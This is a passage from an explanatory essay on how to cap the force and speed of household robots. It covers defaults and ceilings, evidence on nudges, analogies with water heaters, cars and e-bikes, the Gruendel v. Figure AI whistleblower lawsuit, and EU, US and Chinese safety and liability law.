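A robot could also ask for help in unfamiliar situations, but it would have to detect its own uncertainty. Sinha and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is hard to measure in a model trained on much of the internet, because it is unclear what would count as unfamiliar. A robot that asks too often would tire the people answering.

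Another objection is that the robot may act on information that is incomplete or out of date. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical AI* that a camera image can leave an object's weight and friction uncertain, and that the scene can change before the robot carries out its plan. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth and has to stop halfway through rinsing it. Later its owner asks it to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and a task record might say that it is. They suggest attaching a restriction to the cloth itself and lifting it only when the robot has fresh evidence that the paint is gone. The same method could keep a robot from handing someone a pan that came off the stove five minutes ago. But a robot would still miss properties it can't sense. Without a sense of smell, for example, it can't detect that milk has gone off.

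A robot may also recognise the danger but have no safe way to stop. The arm that spilled water in an emergency stop needed to stop slightly more slowly and gently, so a kitchen robot carrying a full cup has to react earlier. Tsai and colleagues would have the robot avoid the person first and then limit the spill. That order makes sense for cold water, but with a pot of boiling water a light bump may be much better than a scald. The best way to stop therefore also depends on the context, and the robot has to work it out in a fraction of a second or have it ready in advance.

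People can also deliberately trick a model into misjudging a scene, whereas nobody can persuade a weak motor to push harder.

### Caps that tighten when someone is near

A compromise is to let the robot move quickly when it is alone and slow it down when someone comes close. Kaplow noted that a rule can be as detailed as any standard, and this compromise would still be a rule if the maker fixed both speeds and the distance in advance. The robot's perception would only determine which speed applies.

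Such a cap could save a lot of time. Suppose a robot may move at 1 metre a second when alone and 0.25 near people, and a fifth of its movement takes place near people. A job with ten minutes of movement at full speed would take 16 minutes, compared with 40 under a permanent limit of 0.25. The saving would be smaller in a cramped home. If a child runs towards the robot at 1.5 metres a second, the robot has to start reacting when the child is about two metres away. This assumes it needs half a second to react and then slows down as quickly as in the lamp example. In a small kitchen with a family in it, someone is nearly always within two metres.

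If the cap depends on detecting people, the robot will apply the wrong cap when detection fails. A blow at 1 metre a second has 16 times the energy of one at 0.25. If the robot overlooks one person in 100, the average energy of a blow is 15% higher than under the permanent limit, assuming it is equally likely to hit people it has noticed and people it hasn't. If it overlooks one in ten, the average is two and a half times what it would be under that limit. The people it overlooks may also be the ones who most need protection, such as a toddler sitting behind an open dishwasher door.

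The maker can reduce this risk by keeping the robot slow until its sensors confirm that nobody is near, so that it stays slow if a camera is blocked. This doesn't help if the software wrongly classifies the room as empty. Hansen and Xu report that their model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume only when the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A household that relied on it would have less protection than a permanent speed limit provides.

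A force cap that tightens near people interferes with tasks that involve touching them. A robot that becomes weaker as it approaches a person can't help lift a fallen man. To help, it would have to distinguish someone who needs its strength from someone who is merely in its way, and it can't do that from proximity alone.

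## What it means to limit a robot by default

A daughter whose father has fallen can see that he needs the robot's strength, even if the robot cannot detect this. She could let it use more force for a few minutes. This requires a robot that normally operates below its full strength and a way for her to raise the limit and lower it again.

A default is the setting that applies until someone entitled to change it does. A ceiling is the highest setting that anyone in the home may choose. Suppose a robot leaves the factory with its arm speed capped at half a metre a second, and the owner can raise the cap to one metre a second. The default is half a metre a second and the ceiling is one, even if the motors could manage two. A ban on a task, such as handling knives, is a default if the owner can lift it in the settings, and a ceiling for that household if only the maker can. A recommendation,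 such as a line in the manual about keeping the robot slow near children, doesn't change what the robot does.

One can therefore favour both a low default and a high ceiling. The daughter's robot might press with up to 80 newtons on an ordinary day, and up to 250 when she needs help with a lift.

But building a robot with a high maximum power adds risk even in homes that never use that power. The low default is only a software limit on strong motors, and a fault could let them run at full force. The default also can't reduce the robot's weight, so a robot heavy enough to lift an adult is still that heavy during light tasks such as folding towels.

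### How strongly defaults hold

Many owners will probably never open a robot's safety settings. A low default protects their households anyway, and only owners who want more power have to change it. The default also shows what is normal, so a parent who doubles the arm speed knows that she is going beyond what the maker chose for most homes.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants to estimate how strongly defaults affect choices. Each dataset compared people who got an option unless they declined it with people who got it only if they asked for it. The average difference between the two groups was 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). In yes-or-no choices, the default raised an option's uptake by 27 percentage points.

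The results varied widely. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 datasets, had no clear effect in ten, and backfired in two. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, points to failures in vaccination, organ donation and financial decisions. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation, or felt that they already had the default option and would be giving it up by choosing another.

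The effort of switching made no measurable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues note that few of the experiments varied it. Governments and companies do vary it. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, and later required a notarised statement. If a robot's owner needed a notarised statement to get a faster arm, the slow setting would be a fixed limit for most owners, even if the maker called it a default.

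Critics have since argued that journals publish successful experiments and leave out failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked for this and found that, if anything, large effects were missing. In 2022, a larger study by Mertens and colleagues covered 212 publications on nudges of all kinds and found an average d of 0.43. But Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for this bias and got 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, their correction reduced d from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43. They called this evidence inconclusive. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similarly negative conclusion about behavioural interventions against climate change.

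This dispute matters a lot in practice. Suppose half of all owners would choose a gentle setting if they had to ask for it. Making it the default would raise that share to about 81% if d is 0.68, but to only 56% if d is 0.12.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average depends on the assumption that true effects are symmetrical around their average. This assumption leads the correction to infer many unpublished negative results, although 91% of the published estimates are positive. Under the same models, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average d of 0.26 to 0.44. This is a fair defence of the claim that some nudges work, but it helps a robot maker less, because the maker doesn't know in advance whether its default will be one of them.

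Most of these experiments also ask for a single choice, while a robot's owner runs into the limit every time the robot can't lift a heavy bag. A maker would do better to count how many of its customers raise the setting, and how soon, than to rely on an average across experiments on pensions, food and organ donation.

### The defence of defaults, and whom it covers

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended defaults by arguing that some arrangement is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some dish first, and a robot has to leave the factory with some speed limit. They said that whoever chooses the arrangement should pick one that leaves people better off by their own standards, and should make it easy for them to choose something else.

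The philosopher Luc Bovens objected in 2009 that such methods "work best in the dark". If people follow a default only because they haven't noticed it, the freedom to change it is worth little to them. In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (2025), Bruns, Fillon and colleagues tested whether telling people about a nudge changes its effect, using 117 results from 23 publications, most of them about defaults. Telling people did not weaken the effect on their behaviour, and on average strengthened it. The gain disappeared when they counted only studies that had a group without any nudge, and most of the experiments took place online with little at stake. Still, a maker probably loses little by telling owners that the arms are slow because children may be nearby, and showing them where to change the setting.

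Openness doesn't fully answer the objection, because an owner who does nothing still lives with a choice someone else made. The maker could instead require the owner to choose a setting before the robot will start. Few owners could say how many newtons of force they want, but most could say whether a small child lives in the home or visits. The maker would still have to decide which setting to use for each answer.

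The larger difficulty is that Thaler and Sunstein defend defaults for people who can change their own setting. If the owner opts out of a slow arm, a toddler on the kitchen floor is exposed to a fast one without having any choice. Because the limit partly protects other people, it is easier to justify steering the owner towards it and harder to justify letting the owner remove it altogether. The case for a ceiling that the owner can't override is therefore strongest where bystanders bear the risk.

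### Water heaters: a default that people mostly left alone

Hot water injures people much faster as it gets hotter. According to BMJ Group's *More than US$500 for each emergency care visit*, water at 120°F (49°C) takes nine minutes to cause a serious burn, and water at 140°F (60°C) can do it in three seconds. PHCPPros' *The continuing scald problem in plumbing systems* describes a 1978 petition to the American consumer safety regulator for a ceiling of 130°F (54°C) on heater settings.

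In 1983, Washington State set a default limit on the temperature of home water heaters. *RCW 19.27A.060* requires manufacturers to preset new heaters to no more than 120°F, and landlords to reset accessible individual heaters for each new tenant. Residents may turn the heater up afterwards, but the manufacturer and the landlord are then no longer liable for damage that results from the change. A tag beside the thermostat warns of burns, and the energy company must repeat the advice with its bills at least once a year.

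Five years later the average temperature of tap water was 50°C, compared with 61°C in 1977, and few people had turned their heaters up after installation. *Tap water burn prevention* (1991) also reports that hospital admissions for these scalds fell from 5.5 a year in the 1970s to 2.4. It credits both the law and education campaigns. The admissions figures are weak evidence of the law's own effect, because the later period begins in July 1979, four years before the law, and includes only 18 patients. The temperatures are more persuasive, because water was below 54°C in 84% of homes with heaters installed after the law, compared with 70% of homes with older ones.

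However, a preset does not guarantee a safe temperature. American water heater manufacturers voluntarily adopted a preset of 120°F in 1988, but in 2011 Shields, McDonald and colleagues, in *Still too hot*, measured the water in 976 Baltimore homes and found it hotter than 120°F in 41% of them. They could not tell whether residents, installers or inaccurate thermostats were responsible. Homes with small tanks had unsafe water more often, and the researchers suspect that residents turn small tanks up to get enough hot water for showers. Owners might likewise raise a robot's limit if the default is too low for their ordinary chores.

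Tap water was at a safe temperature in 85% of homes with electric heaters and 55% of homes with gas heaters. Adjusting an electric heater takes a licensed professional, which may explain much of the gap, though the heaters also differ in other ways. If so, a default that is harder to change protects more people than one that anybody can change with a dial.

With a water heater, as with a robot, the person at risk is often a child who had no say in the setting. But the heater stays in one place, and an adult can test the bath before putting the child in. A robot can move to where the child is, perhaps while every adult is in another room.

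Water heaters also have a solution that a robot lacks. *Preventable Burns from Domestic Tap Water* explains that people have traditionally kept hot water at 60°C or more to stop the growth of Legionella, a bacterium that causes a dangerous pneumonia. A mixing valve allows the tank to stay that hot by adding cold water before the water reaches the tap. The robot's equivalent would be to use full force on furniture and gentle force on people. Unlike the valve, which cools the water no matter who is using it, the robot would have to detect what it was touching.

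### Speed assistance: a default that returns with every journey

Since July 2024 every new car sold in the EU has had intelligent speed assistance. The system uses a camera and a digital map to determine the speed limit, and warns the driver who exceeds it. The Car Expert's *What is Intelligent Speed Assist and can you turn it off?* explains that some cars also make the accelerator harder to press, which the driver can override by pressing more firmly. Drivers can also switch the system off, though Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars* notes that it has to come back on whenever the car starts.

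Some drivers switch it off. Brake's *Choosing a new vehicle* reports that 10.9% of drivers in a British survey said they had done so. The survey covered 2,016 car drivers in March 2025, according to Brake's *Vehicle safety technology*. The share who switch it off may be higher among drivers whose cars have it. Professional drivers seem less patient with such systems. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that nearly one in five of more than 500 German truck drivers often switched off their assistance systems. Neither survey shows how many crashes the systems prevented.

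Errors give drivers a reason to stop trusting the warnings. Thatcham Research, a British car-testing centre, found that the worst car it tested showed the right speed limit for 91.3% of the distance driven. But InsideEVs' *The EU Wants To Use Satellites* reports that the same car was right at only 74.3% of the places where the limit changed. Similarly, if a kitchen is empty for most of the day, a robot that slows down for people could be right about whether anyone is there 99% of the time and still miss the moments when a child walks in.

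Cars also show how a default and a ceiling can work together. Volvo has limited its new cars to 180 km/h since 2020, whatever the driver wants. Volvo and Ford also offer special keys that let an owner set a lower top speed for someone who borrows the car, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026). A robot's owner could similarly lower the limit on its power before leaving it with a babysitter.

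A household robot is closer to Tesla's supervised self-driving software than to an ordinary car with speed assistance. A driver who overrides speed assistance is watching the road and chooses to go faster. Tesla's software controls the speed itself while a human keeps watch, and a robot's owner will often not be watching. Although the EU lets human drivers override a speed warning, a Swedish transport authority recommended voting against the software's release across Europe unless Tesla removes its ability to exceed legal limits, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says that member states could vote on the system on 15 December 2026.

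### E-bikes: a ceiling that riders can defeat

EU Regulation 168/2013 treats an e-bike as an ordinary bicycle only if its motor has a continuous rated power of at most 250 watts and stops assisting at 25 km/h. Lawmakers set these limits, and neither the shop nor the rider may lift them for ordinary use on public roads. Riders who want to go faster can buy a "speed pedelec", which assists up to 45 km/h but counts as a moped and so carries duties such as insurance. US federal law allows a low-speed electric bicycle less than 750 watts, so the European figure is partly a political choice.

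Some riders get around the limit with a tuning kit that reports a false speed to the motor. If the kit reports half the true speed, the motor keeps helping up to 50 km/h, when bike and rider have four times the kinetic energy they had at 25 km/h. It is hard to establish how many riders do this. Police checks overstate the share if officers mainly stop bikes that already look too fast, and surveys understate it if riders don't admit to breaking the law. Measuring the tampering rate reliably would require inspecting randomly chosen bikes, much like the temperature measurements in Baltimore.

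Someone could use the same trick to get around a low software cap on a robot with strong motors, since its software also relies on sensors that can be fooled. But the two cases differ, because a rider feels the extra speed and is usually the first to get hurt in a fall. The owner of a modified robot may notice only that the chores get done faster, and the robot could hurt a guest who knows nothing about the change.

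### Three levels for one household

The following scheme is an illustration, and its limits are invented and untested. A woman lives with her father, who weighs 70 kg and sometimes falls, and her small nephew often visits. Their robot weighs 30 kg. The scheme assumes that both adults are entitled to unlock more power.

| | Everyday | Chores | Assisted lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 80 N | 140 N | 250 N |
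| Payload | 2 kg | 10 kg | 25 kg of a person's weight, in a sling |
| Arm speed | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| Heat and blades | No | Yes | No |
| What unlocks it | Nothing: it is the default | An adult types a code on the robot | The daughter squeezes a switch in the sling's handle |
| For how long | No limit | One job, at most 30 minutes | While she squeezes, at most five minutes |
| Who must be present | Nobody | That adult, and no small child in the room | The daughter and her father, who agrees if he can |
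| What reverts automatically | Nothing to revert | Back to everyday when the job or time ends, the adult leaves or the robot restarts | Back to everyday once the father is safely down |

The highest level allows the robot more force than the others but less speed, and the robot may not handle hot or sharp things at that level. A code is safer than a spoken command, which a child or a television could give. The switch is in the sling's handle because the daughter needs both hands for the lift.

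The robot must not switch to a lower level while it is holding something. If the daughter let go of the handle halfway through the lift and the force dropped to 80 newtons at once, her father would fall. The robot first has to lower him, which takes four seconds from a height of 40 cm at the permitted speed. Likewise, when the half hour for chores runs out, the robot should refuse new jobs and put down the pot it is carrying.

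**A visiting child.** If the nephew arrives without warning, nobody has to remember a child setting, because the everyday level already applies. The danger is that he runs into the kitchen while the robot is carrying a pot at the chores level. If the adults unlock that level 300 times a year for the full half hour, it is active for 150 hours, about 3% of the household's waking hours. The share would be higher during his visits, since families often cook when they have visitors. While the chores level is active, the scheme depends on the adult or the robot's cameras noticing him in time.

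Suppose the father falls while his daughter is at work, and a chair lands on him. He can't reach the keypad. At the everyday level, the robot can call his daughter or an ambulance and bring him a blanket, but 80 newtons may not be enough to move the chair. The scheme could include a spoken emergency phrase that raises the force to 140 newtons for ten minutes, keeps the ban on heat and blades, and calls the daughter at the same time. The nephew might say the phrase for fun, but she would at least find out from the call. Unlocking the assisted lift from her office would not help, because the robot can support only 25 of her father's 70 kg.

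The daughter unlocks the chores level so the robot can carry a pot, the phone rings, and she forgets to switch back. Suppose this happens after one unlock in 20, or 15 times a year. Without a timer, the robot might stay at the higher level for another ten hours each time, or 150 hours a year. The timer limits the total to seven and a half hours, or less if the robot detects that she has left the room.

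The timer's drawback is that the adults have to retype the code for every job. At ten seconds each, 300 unlocks a year take 50 minutes, which seems bearable. But if they needed the code for every cup of tea, they might well write it on the robot's chest, and then any visitor who can read could unlock the chores level.

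## Who sets the limits now: standards, law and company decisions

An adult with the right code can switch a robot to a higher power level, but the maker decides what the levels are, whether there is a code and how strong the motors are. Makers have a lot of freedom in this because neither the EU nor the United States sets a maximum force for a home robot. In Europe, they generally have to assess a robot's risks before they sell it, and courts in most countries can make them pay damages after it injures someone. The most detailed public account of how one company used this freedom comes from its former head of product safety, who is suing the company.

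### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, an engineer with more than 20 years' experience in robot safety, filed his complaint against Figure on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Most of what the public knows about events inside the company comes from his account, and no court seems to have ruled on any of it.

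Even his starting date varies between reports. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post with an unusually full chronology, gives his official starting date as 7 October 2024, while DigiconAsia's *AI startup sued by whistleblower for alleged unsafe humanoid robots* (2025) gives March 2025. The earlier date fits better because the complaint describes his dealings with Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, at the start of 2025.

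Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint, in which Gruendel says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risks. He says Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved his plan to fix this but told him they disliked written product requirements. A force cap is one such requirement, and if a company has none, its engineers can make a robot's arm faster without exceeding any set limit.

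Gruendel says that early in 2025 Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in homes. He says he wrote a safety roadmap and held a meeting about it, which Adcock skipped. He then sent Adcock a shorter version and got no reply. Investors saw a fairly thorough safety plan and liked it. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports Gruendel's claim that Figure "gutted" the plan the same month it closed a large investment round. Gruendel says he had told the company's leaders that this could look fraudulent. He also alleges that Figure removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

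The best-known allegation concerns an impact test on 28 July 2025 with Figure 02, the predecessor of the model that Figure later placed in homes. According to the complaint, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force at which pain begins. Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. DigiconAsia puts the fracture force at 890 newtons, which implies a blow of more than 1,780 newtons.

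These numbers are hard to interpret without the test report. In laboratory experiments, foreheads have withstood several thousand newtons while cheekbones have broken at less than 1,000, so 890 newtons is a cautious threshold for skull fracture. The peak force also depends on what the robot hit, since a steel plate gives a higher reading than a padded dummy. A test at full speed measures what the hardware can do, which may be far more than a home setting would allow. But even if the test overstated the force fivefold, the blow would still have been four times the pain threshold.

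The refrigerator incident is more relevant to software limits. Gruendel alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee standing next to it and punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the steel door. DigiconAsia adds that the blow landed inches from the employee's head, but the passage Gizmodo quotes doesn't include that detail. If the incident happened as Gruendel describes, any software cap the robot had at the time failed to prevent a dangerous blow.

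The day after the impact test, a vice-president told Gruendel that he was getting a raise of $10,000 a year and praised his "continued growth and impact". Gruendel says he then warned Adcock that the robot could cause "severe permanent injury", got no answer, and urged Edelberg to keep staff away from the robots. He also pressed for an emergency stop button, which he says the company first supported and then mostly abandoned. Figure dismissed him on 2 September. The longer accounts date the warning about skulls to July, which is more plausible than the September date in Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*. A September warning would have come a day or two at most before the dismissal.

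A Figure spokesperson told the broadcaster CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. Gruendel says Figure told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction. His raise five weeks earlier also makes poor performance a less likely reason, though whoever approved it may not have known what other managers thought of him. A LinkedIn post from June 2025 in which Gruendel praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" is weak evidence against him, because it was about the battery and few employees criticise their employer in public.

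DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary by a French law firm, sets out Gruendel's three claims under Californian law. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Section 98.6 covers complaints about working conditions and presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. He was dismissed 36 days after the impact test. The third claim is wrongful termination in violation of public policy. Gruendel is seeking lost wages, compensation and punitive damages, and has asked for a jury trial.

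A year later, there are no public reports of a ruling, a settlement or a counterclaim. A win for Gruendel would not establish that Figure 02 can fracture a skull, because a jury could find for him on the section 1102.5 claim if it decides that he reasonably believed Figure was breaking the law and lost his job for reporting it. If the court makes the test records public, they would be better evidence about the robot than the verdict.

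The lawsuit relies heavily on workplace safety because Figure's employees were standing next to the robots. American employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, and inspectors can fine them before anyone gets hurt. That duty doesn't extend to a customer's home, so a toddler beside the same robot would have less legal protection before an injury than Figure's employees had.

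### The rules outside the company

Several standards and laws affect how strong a home robot is allowed to be. Only the factory standard gives limits for contact with a person, and it excludes homes.

| Rule | Covers home robots? | Limits contact force? | Requires a risk assessment? | Assigns blame after an injury? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 (personal care robots) | Yes | No | Yes, if the maker follows it | No |
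| ISO 10218 (industrial robots) | No | Yes | Yes, if the maker follows it | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Probably | No | Yes | No, but authorities can order a recall |
| EU AI Act | Probably, from August 2028 | No | Yes, for high-risk systems | No, but authorities can impose fines |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Yes | No | No | No, but it allows recalls and fines |
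| US state liability law | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Chinese product law | Yes | Apparently not | Not in general | Yes |

ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the standard that most closely fits household robots. It covers robots that carry people, robots that assist a person's movements, and "mobile servant robots", which travel around and handle objects. It excludes toys, medical devices and anything faster than 20 km/h. It is mainly meant to protect people, including bystanders, but also covers pets and property where appropriate. Makers have to consider that the people around the robot differ in knowledge and physical condition, and that the robot may make a wrong decision on its own.

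The standard requires the maker to assess the risk and specifies how reliable safety functions such as speed control and the emergency stop must be, but it sets no limit on how hard a servant robot may push a child. The reliability scale, called "performance levels", comes from general machine safety. At level d, for instance, a safety function must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Two makers could both meet that level, one with a force cap of 80 newtons and the other with 250, if each could justify its cap in its own risk assessment.

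ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots in general, at work and at home, and has sent national bodies a draft to vote on. The 2014 edition applies until the new one replaces it.

ISO 10218 contains the contact limits for industrial robots, but its scope excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. DGUV explains that nobody can rule out a collision when people and robots work together, so any strain on the worker has to stay low and tolerable. Excluding consumer and public robots makes sense because the standard assumes that a specialist installs the robot for a known task and that an employer trains the adults who work beside it, while at home nobody redoes the risk assessment when circumstances change, for example when a baby arrives.

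Neither standard deals fully with a robot that falls over when it loses power. A working group is writing ISO 25785-1, reportedly due by 2028, for robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they balance on legs or wheels. But its title restricts it to industrial mobile robots. A home humanoid might therefore still not be fully covered, because the household standard was written mostly with stable machines in mind and the balancing standard is being written for factories. Makers could choose to apply the balancing rules to home robots, and a court might ask a maker that had not done so to explain why.

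### Who writes the standards

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, and its robotics committee is TC 299. The national bodies appoint experts, most of whom work for robot makers, component suppliers, testing companies, research institutes and accident insurers. Roberta Nelson Shea, who asked about the "wimpy" robot with a knife, has led the group that writes the industrial safety standard while working for a robot maker. A draft standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

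This gives the committee people who know how robots fail, but it also gives companies a say in rules that raise their own costs. Parents of small children have no delegate of their own. Some consumer organisations take part, but manufacturers can send someone to years of meetings much more easily than they can.

ISO standards are voluntary, but lawmakers can give them legal effect. If the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a machine that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Makers may use another method if they show that it is as safe, but most prefer the standard. The Commission listed the European version of ISO 13482 under the current machinery law, but the standard contains no force limit, so makers can't use it to choose one.

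### Europe: an assessment before sale, and liability after

On 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces a 2006 directive. A maker must identify a machine's hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them, first through design changes and then through guards and warnings, as in ISO 12100. It then declares that the machine complies and attaches the CE mark. For most machines, the maker may do all of this itself.

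The Regulation is stricter about machine learning. If a machine contains a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to perform a safety function, an independent body has to assess that system. If a robot slows down when a learned model detects a child, the model is performing a safety function, and the maker may need outside approval for it. Ordinary code can enforce a fixed cap on arm speed, such as half a metre a second, and this requirement doesn't apply to it. This makes a robot with a fixed cap cheaper to bring to market than one that adjusts to the people around it. The wording leaves it unclear whether a model that the maker trained once and then froze counts as self-evolving.

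Another requirement fits generalist robots poorly. A self-evolving control system must not make a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". These limits are easy to define for a robot that stacks boxes, but a robot that takes any spoken request has no short list of tasks. Its maker might describe the task as housework in general, which would hardly limit the robot, or list permitted chores and block the rest, which would amount to a set of task bans. An assessor would find the list easier to check.

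The Regulation may also not cover every home robot. It excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, such as washing machines. A humanoid that washes dishes might seem to be an appliance too, but one that also steadies its owner on the stairs does much more than housework. The Commission has listed ISO 13482 under machinery law, which suggests that such robots count as machinery. A robot that didn't would still have to be safe under the EU's rules for radio equipment and general product safety, but the special provisions on machine learning wouldn't apply.

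The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Providers have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI built into such products. The Act is designed to fit existing product checks, so a robot maker would probably meet these requirements as part of its machinery assessment. The Act doesn't limit speed or force either.

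The new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Anyone who is injured can claim, including someone who did not buy the robot, such as a visiting child.

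The directive treats software as a product and makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court has to presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This matters for a robot that runs on a neural network, because a parent cannot find out why it moved the way it did.

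### The United States and China

A company can sell a home robot in the United States without a federal safety agency's approval. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can write mandatory standards, but the Consumer Product Safety Act requires it to rely on a voluntary standard if that would reduce the risk adequately and most companies are likely to comply. The CPSC acts mainly after products reach the market. A maker must tell the agency within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the agency can seek a recall.

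Most of the pressure before a sale therefore comes from possible lawsuits. State courts decide these cases, and many follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of product liability law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. It treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. If a robot injured someone, that person's lawyers might argue that a slower arm was a reasonable alternative. The jury would then weigh the drawbacks of the slower arm against the injuries it would have prevented, much as in the calculation for the family with a toddler.

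China has so far relied on guidance and recommended standards. It has adopted ISO 13482 as a recommended national standard, marked GB/T rather than the GB used for mandatory ones. In late 2025 the industry ministry set up a committee to write standards for humanoids, with the founder of Unitree among its deputy heads. A framework published in early 2026 includes a branch for safety and ethics. This work does not yet seem to have produced a mandatory force limit for home humanoids. China's Civil Code makes producers liable for harm from defective products and requires warnings or recalls for defects discovered after sale. Thousands of cheap Chinese robots are already on their way to customers, so the number in homes could grow quickly before detailed rules exist.

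### Foreseeable misuse

A maker cannot escape these duties by writing "keep away from children" in the manual. The Machinery Regulation requires it to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use not intended in the instructions that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. ISO 12100 uses almost the same definition and mentions lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children. In a home, a child will predictably hang from the robot's arm, and an adult will write the unlock code on its chest. Someone covering the robot's fingertip sensors by putting an oven glove on its hand is harder to foresee, but after the first such accident every maker would have to expect it.

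The duty favours low limits where a limit is cheap and works for everyone. The *Restatement* says that a warning does not replace a safer design if the maker could reasonably have designed the danger out. An arm that moves slowly near the floor is an example of a safer design. The duty favours warnings where the danger is part of what makes the product useful. A kitchen knife has to be sharp, and a maker might argue that a robot that serves tea has to carry hot water.

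Liability also gives makers a reason to set limits too low. A maker may be sued if its robot scalds someone, but it owes nothing if the robot refuses to carry a pot and the owner gets scalded carrying it. The man with the tremor could expect 0.3 scalds a year if he carried his own pots and 0.03 if the robot did. At $20,000 per scald, the robot would save him $5,400 a year and raise its maker's expected liability from nothing to as much as $600. He would gladly pay the extra $600. But if a grandchild lived with him, the expected liability could reach $15,000 a year, far more than the $5,988 a year that NEO rents for. A maker that cannot tell these homes apart will probably bar its robots from carrying hot liquids in both.

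This pressure is weaker on a maker with few assets. A start-up that would go bankrupt after a few large claims may care more about its next demonstration to investors than about damages it could never pay. Insurers could restore some of the pressure by charging more for stronger robots, though they have little accident data on which to base their prices.

### When someone raises the limit

If an owner raises a cap through a setting that the maker provided, the maker is still responsible for the robot's safety at that setting. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" only if, among other things, the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned it, and a maker that provides a setting has planned for its use. The maker therefore has to assess the robot at its highest setting as well as at its default, which is a good reason not to let owners raise the cap much higher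 than most customers need.

The owner may be at fault too. A father who doubles the arm speed while his daughter is playing on the floor could be negligent under national law. But if the robot was also defective, the EU's liability directive does not let the maker pay the child less because the father contributed to the injury. The maker can only try to recover part of the money from him. The sales contract cannot change this, because the directive bars makers from excluding liability to an injured person.

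The situation is different if the owner overrides a limit that the maker meant to be final. New York's highest court has ruled on similar changes to machines in two cases. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastics moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. The court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a design that someone else had substantially altered. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old lost his hand in a supermarket's meat grinder after someone had removed the guard. The court held that a maker may still have a duty to warn people about using the machine without its guard, even if the removal rules out a claim about the design.

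A robot maker could therefore probably defend itself if an owner installed hacked software to bypass a force cap. The defence would be weaker if the maker knew that thousands of owners had already done so. It could then warn them or, unlike the manufacturer of a meat grinder, send an update that fixes the vulnerability. A workshop that sold such modifications could itself become the manufacturer under EU law, with all of a manufacturer's duties.

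If the maker raises a limit through an update, it remains responsible. The directive makes it liable for defects that arise after the sale from software under its control, including those caused by a missing safety update. So if 1X lifts the ban on cooking in 2028, a robot that was safe when it left the factory in 2027 could become defective. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to log the versions of safety software uploaded to them and to keep these logs for five years. After a scald, investigators could at least establish which limit was in force and which update had changed it.

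## Who should set the limits: manufacturer, owner, household or public authority

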